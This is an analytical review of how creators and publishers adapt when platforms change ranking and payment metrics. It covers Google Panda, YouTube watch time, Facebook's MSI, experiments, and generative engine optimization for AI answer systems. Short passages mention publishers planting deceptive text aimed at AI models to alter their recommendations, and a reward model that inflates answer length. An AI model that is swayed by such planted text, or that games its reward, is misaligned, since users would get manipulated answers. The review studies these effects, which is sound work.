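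Creators may also think further ahead than the models assume. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, consider creators who plan for the future but value later rewards less than immediate ones. The platform learns from viewers' reactions, and standard learning methods make smaller updates as evidence accumulates. Over time, a good video does less to improve a creator's future recommendations, so creators put in less effort. If cost is the square of quality and the updates shrink in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the round number, the upper limit on quality falls about tenfold between round 100 and round 10,000. Penalizing creators for poor content can keep their effort from fading, although the model assumes they plan all their content at the start.

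Another weakness is that many of the models give every creator the same fixed cost function. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) lets creators differ in ability. If the platform recommends only content above a minimum quality, able creators do just enough to reach the minimum and less able ones drop out. The platform may also want to show some viewers content that isn't worth their time, because their attention rewards creators for making better content, which other viewers value more.

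How much creators invest also depends on whether only the winner gets exposure. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026) compares a policy of always recommending the best item with one of choosing at random among all but the worst. Suppose there are three creators and cost is the square of quality. In the symmetric equilibrium, creators' average quality is 0.50 under the first policy and 0.56 under the second, because more of them have a realistic chance of exposure. But the average quality of the item recommended to the viewer is 0.75 under the first and only 0.62 under the second. A platform that judged the policies by the average quality of uploads would therefore choose the one that is worse for viewers.

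Creators may not be at an equilibrium. If they adjust gradually, the platform may change its rule before they reach one. In complex settings, the equilibrium is also too hard to calculate. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) therefore simulates creators who make small improvements and compares the results under four payment rules. This avoids assuming that creators find the best possible response, but the results still depend on where the creators start and which changes they try.

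Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, reviewed models of recommendation systems and found that most are designed to predict or control the systems' effects, leaving room for more work on monitoring real interactions. The experiments on film and music data fit that description, because they use real people's tastes for the audiences but simulate the creators, who respond as the researchers programmed them to.

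## What happened when online platforms changed their ranking metrics?

The three best-known changes to platforms' ranking metrics are Google's in 2011, YouTube's in 2012 and Facebook's in 2018. Less famous changes to payment rules provide better evidence of how creators respond, because they affected some creators but not others who were otherwise very similar.

### Google's Panda update

Before 2011, companies known as content farms looked up what people were searching for and produced cheap articles to match. The Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011) gives eHow as an example. The method worked because Google's ranking formula put many of these pages near the top of its search results.

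In February 2011 Google changed its search ranking formula in an update called Panda, which noticeably affected 11.8 percent of searches in the United States. Google explained in *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) that the update would rank sites lower if they copied others or offered little of use, and higher if they had original research, reporting and analysis. Google did not give the formula.

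Google checked its Panda update against data from a browser extension that let people block sites from their search results. The update had lowered the rankings of 84 percent of the several dozen most-blocked sites. This was a fairly independent check, because Google had not used the extension's data to design the update. In April, Google (2011) extended Panda to all searches in English and began using data on blocked sites in its rankings. After that, the blocking data was no longer an independent check, and publishers had a reason to block their competitors.

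Google's *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011) criticized some publishers for having "fixated" on Panda and advised them to think about their readers instead of Google's signals. According to Wikipedia's *Google Panda*, other publishers protested that sites that had copied their articles now ranked above them, and Google asked for examples.

There is much less evidence about what publishers wrote afterwards. Search Engine Land's *Lookback* credits Panda with a huge effect on content strategies for years, but that is a trade publication's judgment, not a measurement. eWeek's *Google Panda Search Upgrade Goes International* reports that Google's head of search, Amit Singhal, said a month after the launch that searchers were finding better results. Google could have achieved that by reordering existing pages, even if no publisher had improved its articles.

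### YouTube's move from views to watch time

In early 2011, YouTube's recommendation team ranked videos mainly by how many views they were likely to get. According to Business Insider, the team used a machine-learning system to maximize clicks, which increased views but frustrated users. A misleading picture could earn a view even if the viewer left after a few seconds.

In August 2012, YouTube explained that its suggestions now favored videos that increased a viewer's total watch time, including time spent on later videos. The company wanted to recommend videos people actually watched and to win some of the hours that households spent on television. It extended the change to search results in October, according to Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*.

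Some creators had already made their videos shorter so that viewers would watch a larger percentage of each, while others had made theirs longer to gain more minutes of viewing. YouTube warned that neither change would necessarily help.

YouTube was trying to increase the total time viewers spent watching videos in a session, which a creator could not easily see. Suppose viewers watch three minutes of a four-minute video and four minutes of a ten-minute one. The short video has the higher percentage watched, 75 against 40, but the long one has more minutes watched. If viewers of the short video then watch six minutes of other videos, while viewers of the long one leave, the session totals are nine minutes for the short video and four for the long one.

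The account of creators' responses comes from what they told YouTube, which did not say how many had changed. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* put average viewing time per video at 3.95 minutes, up from 3.39 in January 2012 and 2.96 in March 2011. But YouTube could have produced that increase by recommending existing longer videos. Some creators had also been making long videos before the change. Will Video for Food, a blog by a YouTube creator, mentions two daily video diaries that had settled on 10 to 15 minutes two or three years earlier.

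It is unclear whether total viewing time rose or fell. Softpedia reported that it fell along with views, whereas YouTube said that it rose immediately. They may have been describing different months. If Softpedia was right, views must have fallen by more than 14 percent since January to outweigh the increase in time per view.

YouTube next added more watch-time figures to the statistics it gave creators. In 2018 it also made watch time a condition for getting paid.

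### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook told its product managers to shift their focus from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. The new metric was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described the scoring system in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, using internal documents obtained by The Wall Street Journal. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points based on how the people involved knew each other.

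Before those adjustments, a post with 1,000 likes and 10 significant comments scored 1,300 points, while a post with 200 likes that started an argument of 100 significant comments scored 3,200.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the change would improve users' well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. According to internal memos, Facebook was also responding to a decline in comments, likes and reshares throughout 2017. Mother Jones (2020), a magazine that relied on Facebook to reach readers, likewise argued that executives were mainly worried about people losing interest in the product.

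Facebook's internal documents contain the most specific evidence about producers. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 percent. Spanish parties told the company that harsh attacks got the most engagement and that "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

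These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that wants to run a negative campaign may have an incentive to blame Facebook. But similar reports from several countries make it less likely that one party invented the explanation. Facebook could have checked the Polish estimate by classifying the party's posts from before and after the change.

BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, also complained to Facebook in the fall of 2018 that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He cited a BuzzFeed post about the faults of white people that had received 16,000 comments, many of them arguments about race or criticism of BuzzFeed. Peretti had a commercial interest in the ranking, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of the year. Breitbart's fell 46 percent and ABC News's 12 percent. These losses gave publishers a reason to respond, but they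 don't show how publishers did so.

Outside researchers mostly measured which posts succeeded, not whether producers changed what they posted. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019) cites data from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that articles on divisive topics had gained engagement. Miami University's *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022) describes a study of local American parties by the political scientist Kevin Reuning and his colleagues. It reports that shares of Republican parties' posts rose elevenfold between the first halves of 2018 and 2019, while shares of Democratic parties' posts rose less than fourfold. The gap opened near the end of 2018, many months after Facebook announced the change. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* quotes the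 researchers as cautioning that the cause is difficult to know.

Constella Intelligence, a security firm cited by Hagey and Horwitz, found that insults and threats on Spanish political Facebook pages rose 43 percent over 15 months. But that period began before the ranking change, with the clashes over Catalan independence in the fall of 2017, which alone could have made people angrier.

Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No". He pointed out that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades. The accusation in the memos was narrower, that the ranking rewarded anger and that publishers and political parties had noticed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to accepting that accusation when he said that people would find ways to exploit any optimization.

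In the spring of 2020, Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts for being likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Staff proposed doing the same for other subjects to correct faults in the company's "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric, but Zuckerberg would not launch the change if it substantially reduced MSI. In August 2021, the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

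Facebook kept changing what it rewarded publishers for. According to research notes on snurb.info, it introduced a penalty on partisan sharing in late 2020. Reliable news sources got many more views per share while the penalty lasted, but lost that advantage when Facebook relaxed it. A publisher that had invested in better journalism to suit the 2020 rule might not have recovered the cost.

### A threshold that creators hadn't noticed

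YouTube used to allow one advertising break in a video shorter than ten minutes and any number in a longer one. Few creators knew this until November 2015, when a new editing tool made the option of adding more breaks obvious. The rule stayed the same, but many creators began making videos just over ten minutes long.

Kerkhof (2021), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, used this episode to study how being able to show more ads affected which topics channels chose. The main analysis covered 10,599 German channels that carried ads and whose typical video had been shorter than ten minutes. Kerkhof counted a video as mainstream if it had a keyword among the 1 percent that attracted the most views in the video's category that month.

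Kerkhof compared channels by how close their videos had been to ten minutes before the tool appeared. A creator of nine-minute videos could cross the threshold more easily than a creator of three-minute ones, and neither had chosen that length with the threshold in mind. Comparing channels that lengthened their videos with those that didn't would have been misleading, because creators who cared most about money might have been more likely both to lengthen their videos and to choose popular topics.

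Each extra minute in a channel's earlier video length made the channel 2.9 percentage points more likely to shift toward videos of 10 to 14 minutes, and made its videos 0.6 points less likely to be mainstream. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect on creators who lengthened their videos because they were already close to the threshold. Their videos became about 20 points less likely to cover a mainstream topic, from a base of 45 percent.

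Kerkhof argues that viewers who dislike advertising can easily find another video on a popular topic, but not on an unusual one. Models in which creators crowd into popular topics usually leave out this motive for avoiding them. The motive may not apply where advertising is unobtrusive. Kerkhof notes that bloggers on a Chinese platform moved toward popular topics when it began sharing revenue from less intrusive advertisements.

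The channels' topics had not been diverging by video length before November 2015. This supports Kerkhof's interpretation over another possible explanation, that YouTube's preference for watch time affected channels with longer videos differently. The divergence grew over the following months and came from channels with at least 1,000 subscribers, which had the most to gain from extra advertising.

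Likes fell by four percentage points as a share of all likes and dislikes, either because the videos were worse or because viewers resented the advertisements.

### New conditions for payment

In February 2018, after advertisers boycotted YouTube over ads shown beside hate speech, the company made it harder for creators to earn advertising money. Until then, a channel needed 10,000 lifetime views, which could amount to as little as 83 hours of viewing because a view could last only 30 seconds. The new rule required 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the previous year. Channels that already qualified under the old rule lost their eligibility if they fell short.

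Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh (2023), in *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply*, studied 484 German channels with between 900 and 1,200 subscribers, comparing those below 1,000 with those above. The two groups had behaved alike before the change. Over the next six months, creators who lost their payments uploaded 2.8 fewer videos a month than the other group. If that gap held across the whole sample, they uploaded about 2.7 videos a month, compared with 5.5 for the others. The creators who lost payments also used fewer keywords, which suggests they covered a narrower range of subjects, and there was weaker evidence that viewers liked their videos less.

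Lost income can explain only part of the fall in uploads, because YouTube said 99 percent of the affected channels had earned less than $100 in the previous year. The fall was concentrated among experienced creators, who may have felt that YouTube no longer valued them. YouTube had invited creators to reapply once they qualified, but the hope of regaining payment evidently did not make up for the discouragement. The estimate of the loss may be too high or too low, because the study excludes the 46 percent of channels in the original data that had left YouTube by 2020.

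TikTok's Creativity Program, which began testing in 2023, paid only for videos longer than a minute. One creator told Fortune (2023) that many others had joined and now prioritized longer videos. Another earned $3,000 to $6,000 a month, up from at most $500 under the previous program. Reporters are more likely to hear from creators who have done well, so these accounts don't establish how common the switch was. The one-minute minimum remains, but International Business Times UK's *TikTok Creators' Rewards Programme Faces Drastic Pay Reductions* reports that some creators are considering leaving because their payments have fallen.

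### Newspapers that publish in two places

Newspapers offer another kind of comparison, because Facebook's ranking affects their posts but not their print editions. In *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, Garz and Szucs (2023) studied German newspapers after Facebook changed its ranking to favor informative news in December 2013 and August 2014. They found that each newspaper's political posts then covered a wider range of viewpoints, with the measure of how concentrated those viewpoints were falling by half a standard deviation.

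Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, examined Facebook's reduction of political content in people's feeds, which the company announced on July 19, 2022. Shen compared Facebook posts by major American newspapers with the print headlines of the same articles, and scored both for phrases that one party in Congress, Democrats or Republicans, used more often than the other.

The more partisan a print headline was, the more the post usually differed from it. For each additional point of slant in print, the gap was 0.71 points larger in the three weeks before the announcement and 0.41 points larger in the three weeks after. Average views per post fell by 27 percent over the same period, while reactions per view stayed about the same, which suggests that the ranking had changed rather than readers' interest. Editors responded within weeks, perhaps because rewording a post takes so little effort.

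The posts became more moderate, but they also followed the slant of print more closely. In another of Shen's regressions, a post's slant rose by 0.34 points for each point of print slant before the announcement, and by 0.63 afterwards. Editors seem to have carried over partisan wording from print that they would previously have changed. This fits Shen's suggestion that rewriting headlines for Facebook was no longer worth the effort.

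The slant score is also crude. A New York Times post that named the Affordable Care Act scored as strongly Democratic, while the print headline, which called it the Care Act, scored as neutral. An editor might use the full name because it is clearer. Shen estimates that changing the algorithm could remove about 90 percent of the slant that newspapers add online, but this figure comes from a simulation, not from what happened in July 2022.

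### What an A/B test misses

Platforms usually A/B test a new ranking by giving it to a random group of viewers and comparing them with viewers who still have the old one. YouTube tested ranking by watch time before extending it to search and reported "less clicking, more watching" (quoted in Whiteside, 2012, *YouTubes’ search is now ranking videos by ‘minutes watched’*).

If a platform tests a new ranking on 1 percent of viewers, creators who adapt to it benefit with only that 1 percent of their audience, so few will adapt. Viewers with the old ranking can also watch the new videos from those who do, so most of the effect of these videos cancels out when the platform compares the two groups.

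The table gives an invented example in which creators respond to a new ranking by padding their videos. The figures are minutes of viewing per person per day.

| | Videos made for the old ranking | Videos made for the new ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers with the old ranking | 40 | 36 |
| Viewers with the new ranking | 42 | 39 |

A small test before the launch finds that viewers watch for 42 minutes under the new ranking and 40 under the old, a gain of two minutes. Suppose the platform then launches the new ranking but keeps a few viewers on the old one for comparison. Once creators have adapted, viewers watch for 39 minutes under the new ranking and 36 under the old, a gain of three, even though viewing has fallen from 40 minutes before the launch to 39. Both tests correctly measure the effect of the ranking on a given set of videos, but not the effect of creators changing their videos.

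Facebook's tests in August 2018 showed that the MSI ranking slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users, but they may have missed harm caused by producers adapting to the ranking. If the tests divided users in the usual way, both groups saw the angrier posts that publishers and parties were already producing, so comparing the groups would not have revealed any harm those posts did to both. In surveys that summer, many users said that the quality of their feeds had dropped. Repeated surveys can capture the effect of adaptation, but they also reflect everything else that has changed.

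Engineers also tend to overlook creators' responses when they build these systems. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, point out that most recommenders choose what suits each user separately, although those choices influence what creators make for everyone. Dean and colleagues add that most simulators used to train and test recommenders treat the supply of content as fixed.

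A test can also change the recommender. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo and Yao (2026) studied a short-video platform's campaign to curb late-night use. The campaign increased late-night engagement by 14.75 percent, and the effect lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. The promoted videos were popular, and the recommender learned from viewers' reactions to show more of them. If the comparison group's recommendations come from the same model, they may change too, which would make the measured effect misleading.

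### Experiments on creators

A platform can instead assign creators to different rewards at random. *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation* (2026) describes a video platform that offered four levels of reward points to creators who had posted on fewer than three days in the previous four weeks. With this design, a platform can measure how much more people upload when it offers them more points. But the experiment ran for only one week in August 2021, too short for anyone to learn a new subject or build a new audience.

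Dividing creators into groups is harder when the experiment concerns ranking, because they compete for the same viewers. Suppose ten creators usually get 100 views each, and the platform boosts five of them. Those five now get 120 views each, and the others get 80. The experiment shows a 50 percent advantage, but if the platform boosted all ten, each would be back at 100. Creators in the comparison group may also copy what works for their boosted rivals, which makes the treatment's effect on content look smaller than it is. Kerkhof raises the similar possibility that creators who gained nothing from the ten-minute threshold still changed their videos because their competitors had.

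Platforms can reduce this interference by changing the ranking for a whole country or language at once, so that most competing creators and their viewers get the same rule. But there are few countries or languages to compare, and each has its own news and fashions. Panda was nearly such an experiment, because Google applied it to American searches in February 2011, to all English searches in April and, as *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) announced, to most other languages in August. For about six months, publishers in German or Spanish worked under the old ranking while American publishers faced the new one. Comparing the articles they produced would have revealed more about adaptation than Google's figures for affected searches, although publishers abroad could anticipate the change and may have started to prepare.

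## How do publishers adapt to AI systems that choose what to quote?

An AI answer system, such as ChatGPT with web search or Google's AI Overviews, uses web pages to answer questions in prose. The system may first determine whether a question needs a web search. If it does, the system retrieves candidate pages, ranks them, and passes the text of the top few to a language model, which writes the answer from that text and cites some of the pages.

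Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, writes the chance of a citation as a product:

chance of citation = chance of a search × chance that the search retrieves the page × chance that the model cites a retrieved page

Suppose the system searches the web to answer half of all questions on a topic, retrieves a certain page in 20 percent of those searches, and cites the page in 30 percent of the answers for which it was retrieved. The page is then cited in 3 percent of all answers on the topic.

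Publishers have little influence over whether an AI system searches before it answers. Martinez describes a study of Swiss queries in which ChatGPT answered without searching 57.8 percent of the time. Publishers can improve the chance that the system retrieves their pages by covering what people ask about and letting its crawler, the program that collects pages, read their sites. The wording of a retrieved page can then affect whether the system cites it.

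### Copying the winner

On the open web, pages, rivals and ranking formulas all change at once, so it is hard to tell why a publisher rewrote something. Researchers have therefore organized competitions in which they control the ranking. In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) had 52 students write texts of up to 150 words for 31 search queries. Usually five students competed for each query over eight rounds, and high rankings improved their course grades. After each round they could read their rivals' texts and see their rankings, but they never saw the formula. The ranking was machine-learned and based on, among other things, how many of the query's words a text contained and how varied its vocabulary was. The researchers penalized keyword stuffing (repeating the query's words excessively).

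Students who lost made their texts more like the winner's. In texts that had lost at least four rounds in a row before winning, features such as the proportion of query words moved toward the levels in earlier winning texts, whether they had started above or below them.

The researchers also trained a program to predict which of the previous round's losers would win the next round, in cases where one of them did. They gave it the changes in the texts but not the ranking formula. They report an accuracy of 88 percent, but that includes every loser the program correctly labeled a loser, and labeling everyone a loser would have scored 75 percent. Their other figures imply that the program picked the winner about 75 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for a random guess.

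Copying the winner makes sense for a writer who doesn't know the formula. Suppose a text's score rises as it uses the query's words more often, reaches a single peak, and then falls. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) notes that a formula can behave this way if it also penalizes low quality. If a text that uses the words three times loses to an otherwise identical one that uses them eight times, the best number must be more than three. The loser should therefore move toward eight, while the winner has no reason to change. Raifer and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, moving toward the winner minimizes a writer's maximum regret, meaning how much worse the writer does than if they had known the formula. The formula they actually used did not have a single peak, but the students behaved much as if it did.

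The students might have converged without copying anyone, because the formula rewarded the same features in every text. *Driving the Herd* (Goren, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2021) tested this by placing the researchers' own texts at the top of some rankings, regardless of how the formula scored them. The experiment had 100 students and 240 competitions of five rounds each. Two students competed for each query, and their other supposed rivals were texts from the 2017 competition.

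| Text placed at the top | How students' texts changed |
|---|---|
| A relevant text of about 30 words | Much shorter over four rounds, then slightly longer |
| A relevant text without the query's words | Fewer query words at first, then more again |
| A text that did not answer the query | Far less relevant |
| A text about one part of the topic | More about that part |

The students were taking a course on search engines and knew that rankings usually reward the query's words. They still removed some of these words from their own texts when the top-ranked text avoided them, for example by calling Barbados "Bimshire". The formula kept rewarding query words in the students' texts, which probably explains why they began putting them back. Five rounds were too few to show whether they would have completely abandoned the false lesson that avoiding query words helps.

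In other competitions, the researchers biased the formula toward the vocabulary of one part of the topic instead of planting a text. The students' vocabulary moved further in that direction than it did with a planted text. But human judges did not find their texts significantly more relevant to that part of the topic than to another part the formula ignored. Students could use the words the formula rewarded without saying much more about the subject.

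### When language models write the pages

In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) used small language models, mainly Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, in place of students in 30-round competitions, and compared some of these with a seven-round competition between students. Like the students, the models copied winners, and their texts were more alike than the students' texts. When Gemma wrote the texts, only about half of the five for each query were still distinct by the end. Changing the author model affected the outcome more than changing the ranking formula.

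The authors in each of these competitions all used the same model and differed only in an assigned persona, such as an English teacher or a professional editor. Sharing a model would by itself make their writing similar. Publishers who use the same few models could have the same problem, but a mixture of models might produce more variety. Telling the authors not to copy preserved more distinct texts, although human judges rated the top texts slightly lower for quality and relevance.

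In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (2025), Bardas, Mordo and colleagues entered GPT-4o in live ranking competitions against students who didn't know they were facing a bot. The bots received examples of past rankings and gained slightly more in rank than the students. Judges found 80 percent of the bots' texts relevant, compared with about 65 percent of the students'. The comparison covered 15 queries and three rounds, so the difference in rank could easily change in a larger test. *RLRF* (2025) reports that models trained on feedback from the ranking formula do better than models given only instructions and examples.

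Publishers may have another reason to write with language models. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) cites evidence that ranking systems built on language models favor text written by language models. A publisher that uses only human writers could then rank lower even if the writing is just as good.

### Editing pages for AI answers

Generative engine optimization, or GEO, means editing a page to make it more visible in AI answers. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, introduced the term and a way to measure that visibility. Each sentence in an answer earns points for the source it cites:

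points = words in the sentence × e^(−position of the sentence ÷ number of sentences)

If a sentence cites several sources, the researchers divide its words equally among them. They then scale the sources' scores to add up to 100 percent. In an answer with four equally long sentences, each citing a different source, the first source scores 35 percent and the last 17 percent. The researchers' formula is based on the assumption that readers pay more attention to the beginning of an answer, but they did not test this on readers.

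"GEO: Generative Engine Optimization" used 1,000 of its benchmark's 10,000 queries for the main test. For each query, GPT-3.5 wrote an answer from the top five Google results. A language model then edited one of the five pages, chosen at random, and GPT-3.5 answered again. Of the nine kinds of edit tested, adding quotations worked best, raising the page's average score from 19.3 to 27.2 percent, a relative gain of 41 percent. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2 percent, while stuffing the page with keywords lowered it to 17.7 percent.

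The edits did not have to be true. One edit added "a staggering 70% increase" to a page about robots, a figure the original had not mentioned. The test therefore cannot show whether a model responds to better evidence or to anything that looks like evidence.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tested their edits on Perplexity, a commercial answer system. Adding quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1. But the researchers uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity did not have to find them. Both tests measure only the last of the three factors in Martinez's product.

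That limits what the results mean for small publishers. When the researchers added citations to all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115 percent and the top page lost 30 percent. They concluded that GEO could help small sites compete with large ones, but a page ranked fifth by Google already outranks nearly every other page on the web. Martinez describes a study of 112 startups. ChatGPT recognized their products 99.4 percent of the time when a question named them, but mentioned them in only 3.3 percent of answers to general questions. Better quotations on a startup's page won't help if the system never retrieves the page.

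### Do the gains last?

Later tests have found much smaller gains from the same edits. In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested the edits with two newer models and a similar visibility score.

| Edit | GPT-3.5, 2023 test | gpt-oss-120b, 2026 test | Llama 3.3 70B, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| Add quotations | 27.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| Add statistics | 25.2 | 23.1 | 22.4 |
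| Cite sources | 24.6 | 21.7 | 21.4 |
| Add technical terms | 22.7 | 21.4 | 19.5 |
| Stuff with keywords | 17.7 | 20.5 | 21.7 |

The gain from quotations fell from 41 percent to 10 percent with one model and 12 percent with the other. Technical terms helped with one of the new models and hurt with the other, while keyword stuffing went from harmful to slightly helpful. The new test also used different editing instructions, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference. Still, a publisher who rewrote a site for GPT-3.5 in 2023 would have had little reason to expect the same benefit from its successors.

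Choosing edits to suit each page worked better. Sourirajan and colleagues trained a model to read all the competing pages and pick a combination from 15 possible edits, which raised visibility by 63 percent with one model and 46 percent with the other. Its advantage shrank as more competing pages were optimized, but more slowly than the advantage of the alternatives did.

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) measured how early an AI system's answer cites a page. It tested edits on about 1,900 queries, some asking for product recommendations and others for information. With GPT-4o mini, only three of 54 combinations of edit and subject produced a statistically significant improvement, and all three involved product recommendations. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no edit produced a significant improvement.

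The most successful edit added a summary for the language model at the top of the page. It moved retail products up by 0.36 places on average, but 61 percent stayed where they were and 13 percent dropped. Putting an unedited page first in the text given to the model moved it up by 2.77 places. Ordinary search ranking may therefore matter more than a page's wording if the answer system passes pages to the model in ranked order.

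Puerto and colleagues say their results differ from the 2023 study's mainly because the two studies used different measures, since a page can supply more of an answer's words without appearing earlier in it. They also argue that the older study's position-adjusted scores support their conclusion, but this is less convincing because those scores rose for eight of the nine edits. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanity's Last Choice* that such studies are also hard to compare because some benchmarks let an optimizer change more of a page than others do, so a larger gain may reflect greater freedom rather than a better method.

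In Puerto and colleagues' simulation, the benefit per page also shrank toward zero as more pages adopted the same edit, largely because the pages in a list can't all move up. Like radio stations buying the Voltair, publishers may end up paying for edits just to keep their place.

An edit can also make a page more likely to be cited once a model retrieves it, but less likely to be retrieved. Martinez describes SAGEO Arena, a 2026 benchmark in which pages had to be retrieved from a collection of 171,003 documents before a model could cite them. Optimizing the main text made pages 9 percent less likely to reach the top 20 search results and 6 percent less likely to be cited. Suppose, for example, that an edit raises the chance that a model cites a retrieved page from 20 to 24 percent but lowers the chance of retrieval from 50 to 40 percent. The overall chance of citation falls from 10 to 9.6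 percent, but a test that gives the page directly to the model would show a 20 percent improvement.

Publishers would struggle to notice such a loss, because the sources cited vary so much from answer to answer. In a 45-day study of four systems that Martinez cites, the overlap between the sources in repeated answers to the same question was about 0.34 to 0.42, where 1 means identical sources and 0 means none in common. If each answer cites ten pages and the overlap is 0.38, two answers share only five or six. The overlap was about as low between answers on the same day as between answers on different days. A publisher who edits a page, asks a question once and sees a new citation therefore has little evidence that the edit caused it.

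The systems also differ from one another. Another study found that 53 percent of the sites cited by Google's AI Overviews were not in Google's top ten results. American radio stations have one dominant set of ratings to study, but web publishers have several hidden and changing metrics, which makes it harder to find an edit that works everywhere.

### What publishers have done so far

Nearly all of this evidence comes from edits made by researchers, and there is much less evidence of what publishers themselves have done. Consultants' advice is a poor substitute because it describes what publishers could buy. Martinez notes that commercial claims often present the "up to 40%" from the 2023 study as a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT, although the study didn't measure clicks and had already given the model the page.

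Watanabe and Nakayashiki conducted one of the few studies of a working website, examining visitor logs after the site changed some of its pages to suit AI answer systems. According to Martinez, total visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the unchanged pages also rose 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew. After allowing for this growth, Watanabe and Nakayashiki estimated that the changes had multiplied visits by 1.82. However, a placebo test, which checks how often similar jumps appear when nothing has changed, gave a p-value of 0.16, so the estimated effect could plausibly be due to chance. The study also covered only one site, so it does not establish how many others made similar changes.

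The evidence on mass-produced pages is also indirect. In an audit of the sources behind AI answers, Allaham and Diakopoulos ran an AI-text detector on 19,154 pages, and it labeled about 16 percent of them AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and 27 percent of the web addresses in the audit led to pages that were unavailable or had no text to classify. More importantly, a single count can't show whether the share is growing or why anyone wrote the pages. A publisher might use AI to attract citations, to rank higher in ordinary search, or to save money.

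Some publishers may prefer to stay out of AI answers. A site can ask an AI company's crawler to keep away, which, if the crawler complies, makes the system less likely to retrieve the site's pages directly. This makes sense for a publisher who expects answers to replace visits, but it gives up any visits that citations would have brought. Counting the sites that block crawlers is not enough to measure this response, because many of them may object to AI companies training models on their work but not to being quoted. It would help to know how many sites block training crawlers but admit search crawlers.

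Publishers can also aim deceptive text at the model itself, and researchers have shown that this can change what commercial systems recommend.

A change in writing style should be easier to detect, because archives preserve old versions of many pages. In a study of 55,393 trending searches that Martinez cites, Google showed an AI Overview for 13.7 percent of all searches but 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions. Publishers whose pages answer questions therefore have more reason to adapt. If quotations, statistics and summaries had been changing at the same rate on these pages as on others before AI Overviews arrived, but multiplied faster on these pages afterward, that would be good evidence that publishers were writing for the new systems.

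## What happens when the metric that trains or ranks AI systems changes?

When an AI developer changes the score it uses in training, the model changes, and the people who supply ratings, text and training tasks may also change what they supply. Suppose a model writes longer answers because its reward model gives them higher scores. That is a result of the developer's own optimization. The raters are adapting if they choose longer answers because the developer pays them for agreeing with one another. Correcting the reward model fixes only the first problem, because the next reward model will still learn from the raters' skewed choices.

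### Paying raters for speed or agreement

Paying raters a flat rate per item rewards speed over accuracy, according to *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement between raters. Someone who earns 50 cents per comparison makes $15 an hour by spending two minutes on each and $7.50 by spending four. Tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments, which can raise agreement for the wrong reasons.

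Quality checks weaken the incentive to rush but don't always remove it. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, paid people to complete its tasks so that it could record how long humans take. When two people both passed an expert's check, the faster one earned two points toward a daily bonus and the slower one earned one. Anyone who had to revise their work earned none. If the rival always passes, a worker who would otherwise finish second earns more on average by rushing to finish first, unless rushing cuts their chance of passing by half or more. The recorded times may therefore be shorter than they would be if people worked at their usual pace.

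Paying raters to agree with each other can hide their disagreements. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer A, 40 percent prefer answer B, and each rater earns a bonus for matching a randomly chosen colleague. If everyone else is honest, a rater who prefers B has a 40 percent chance of earning the bonus by choosing B and a 60 percent chance by choosing A. If all the raters reason this way, they all choose A, and the reward model is trained on labels that don't reflect the 40 percent who preferred B.

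In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people compared answers from anonymous models, and the longer answer won 72 percent of the votes that picked a winner. A rater who always chose the longer answer would have matched most of those votes without reading either answer.

One remedy is to hide check questions with known answers among ordinary ones and pay a bonus to raters who do well on them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who judges carefully with probability θ and otherwise flips a coin. If the right answer is certain, the rater gives it with probability (1 + θ) ÷ 2, so a careful rater (θ = 1) scores 100 percent and a careless one (θ = 0) scores 50. If people split 60 to 40 on the question, the scores are 60 and 50 percent, and it takes many more questions to tell the two raters apart. The check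 questions also have to look like the others, or raters will save their effort for them.

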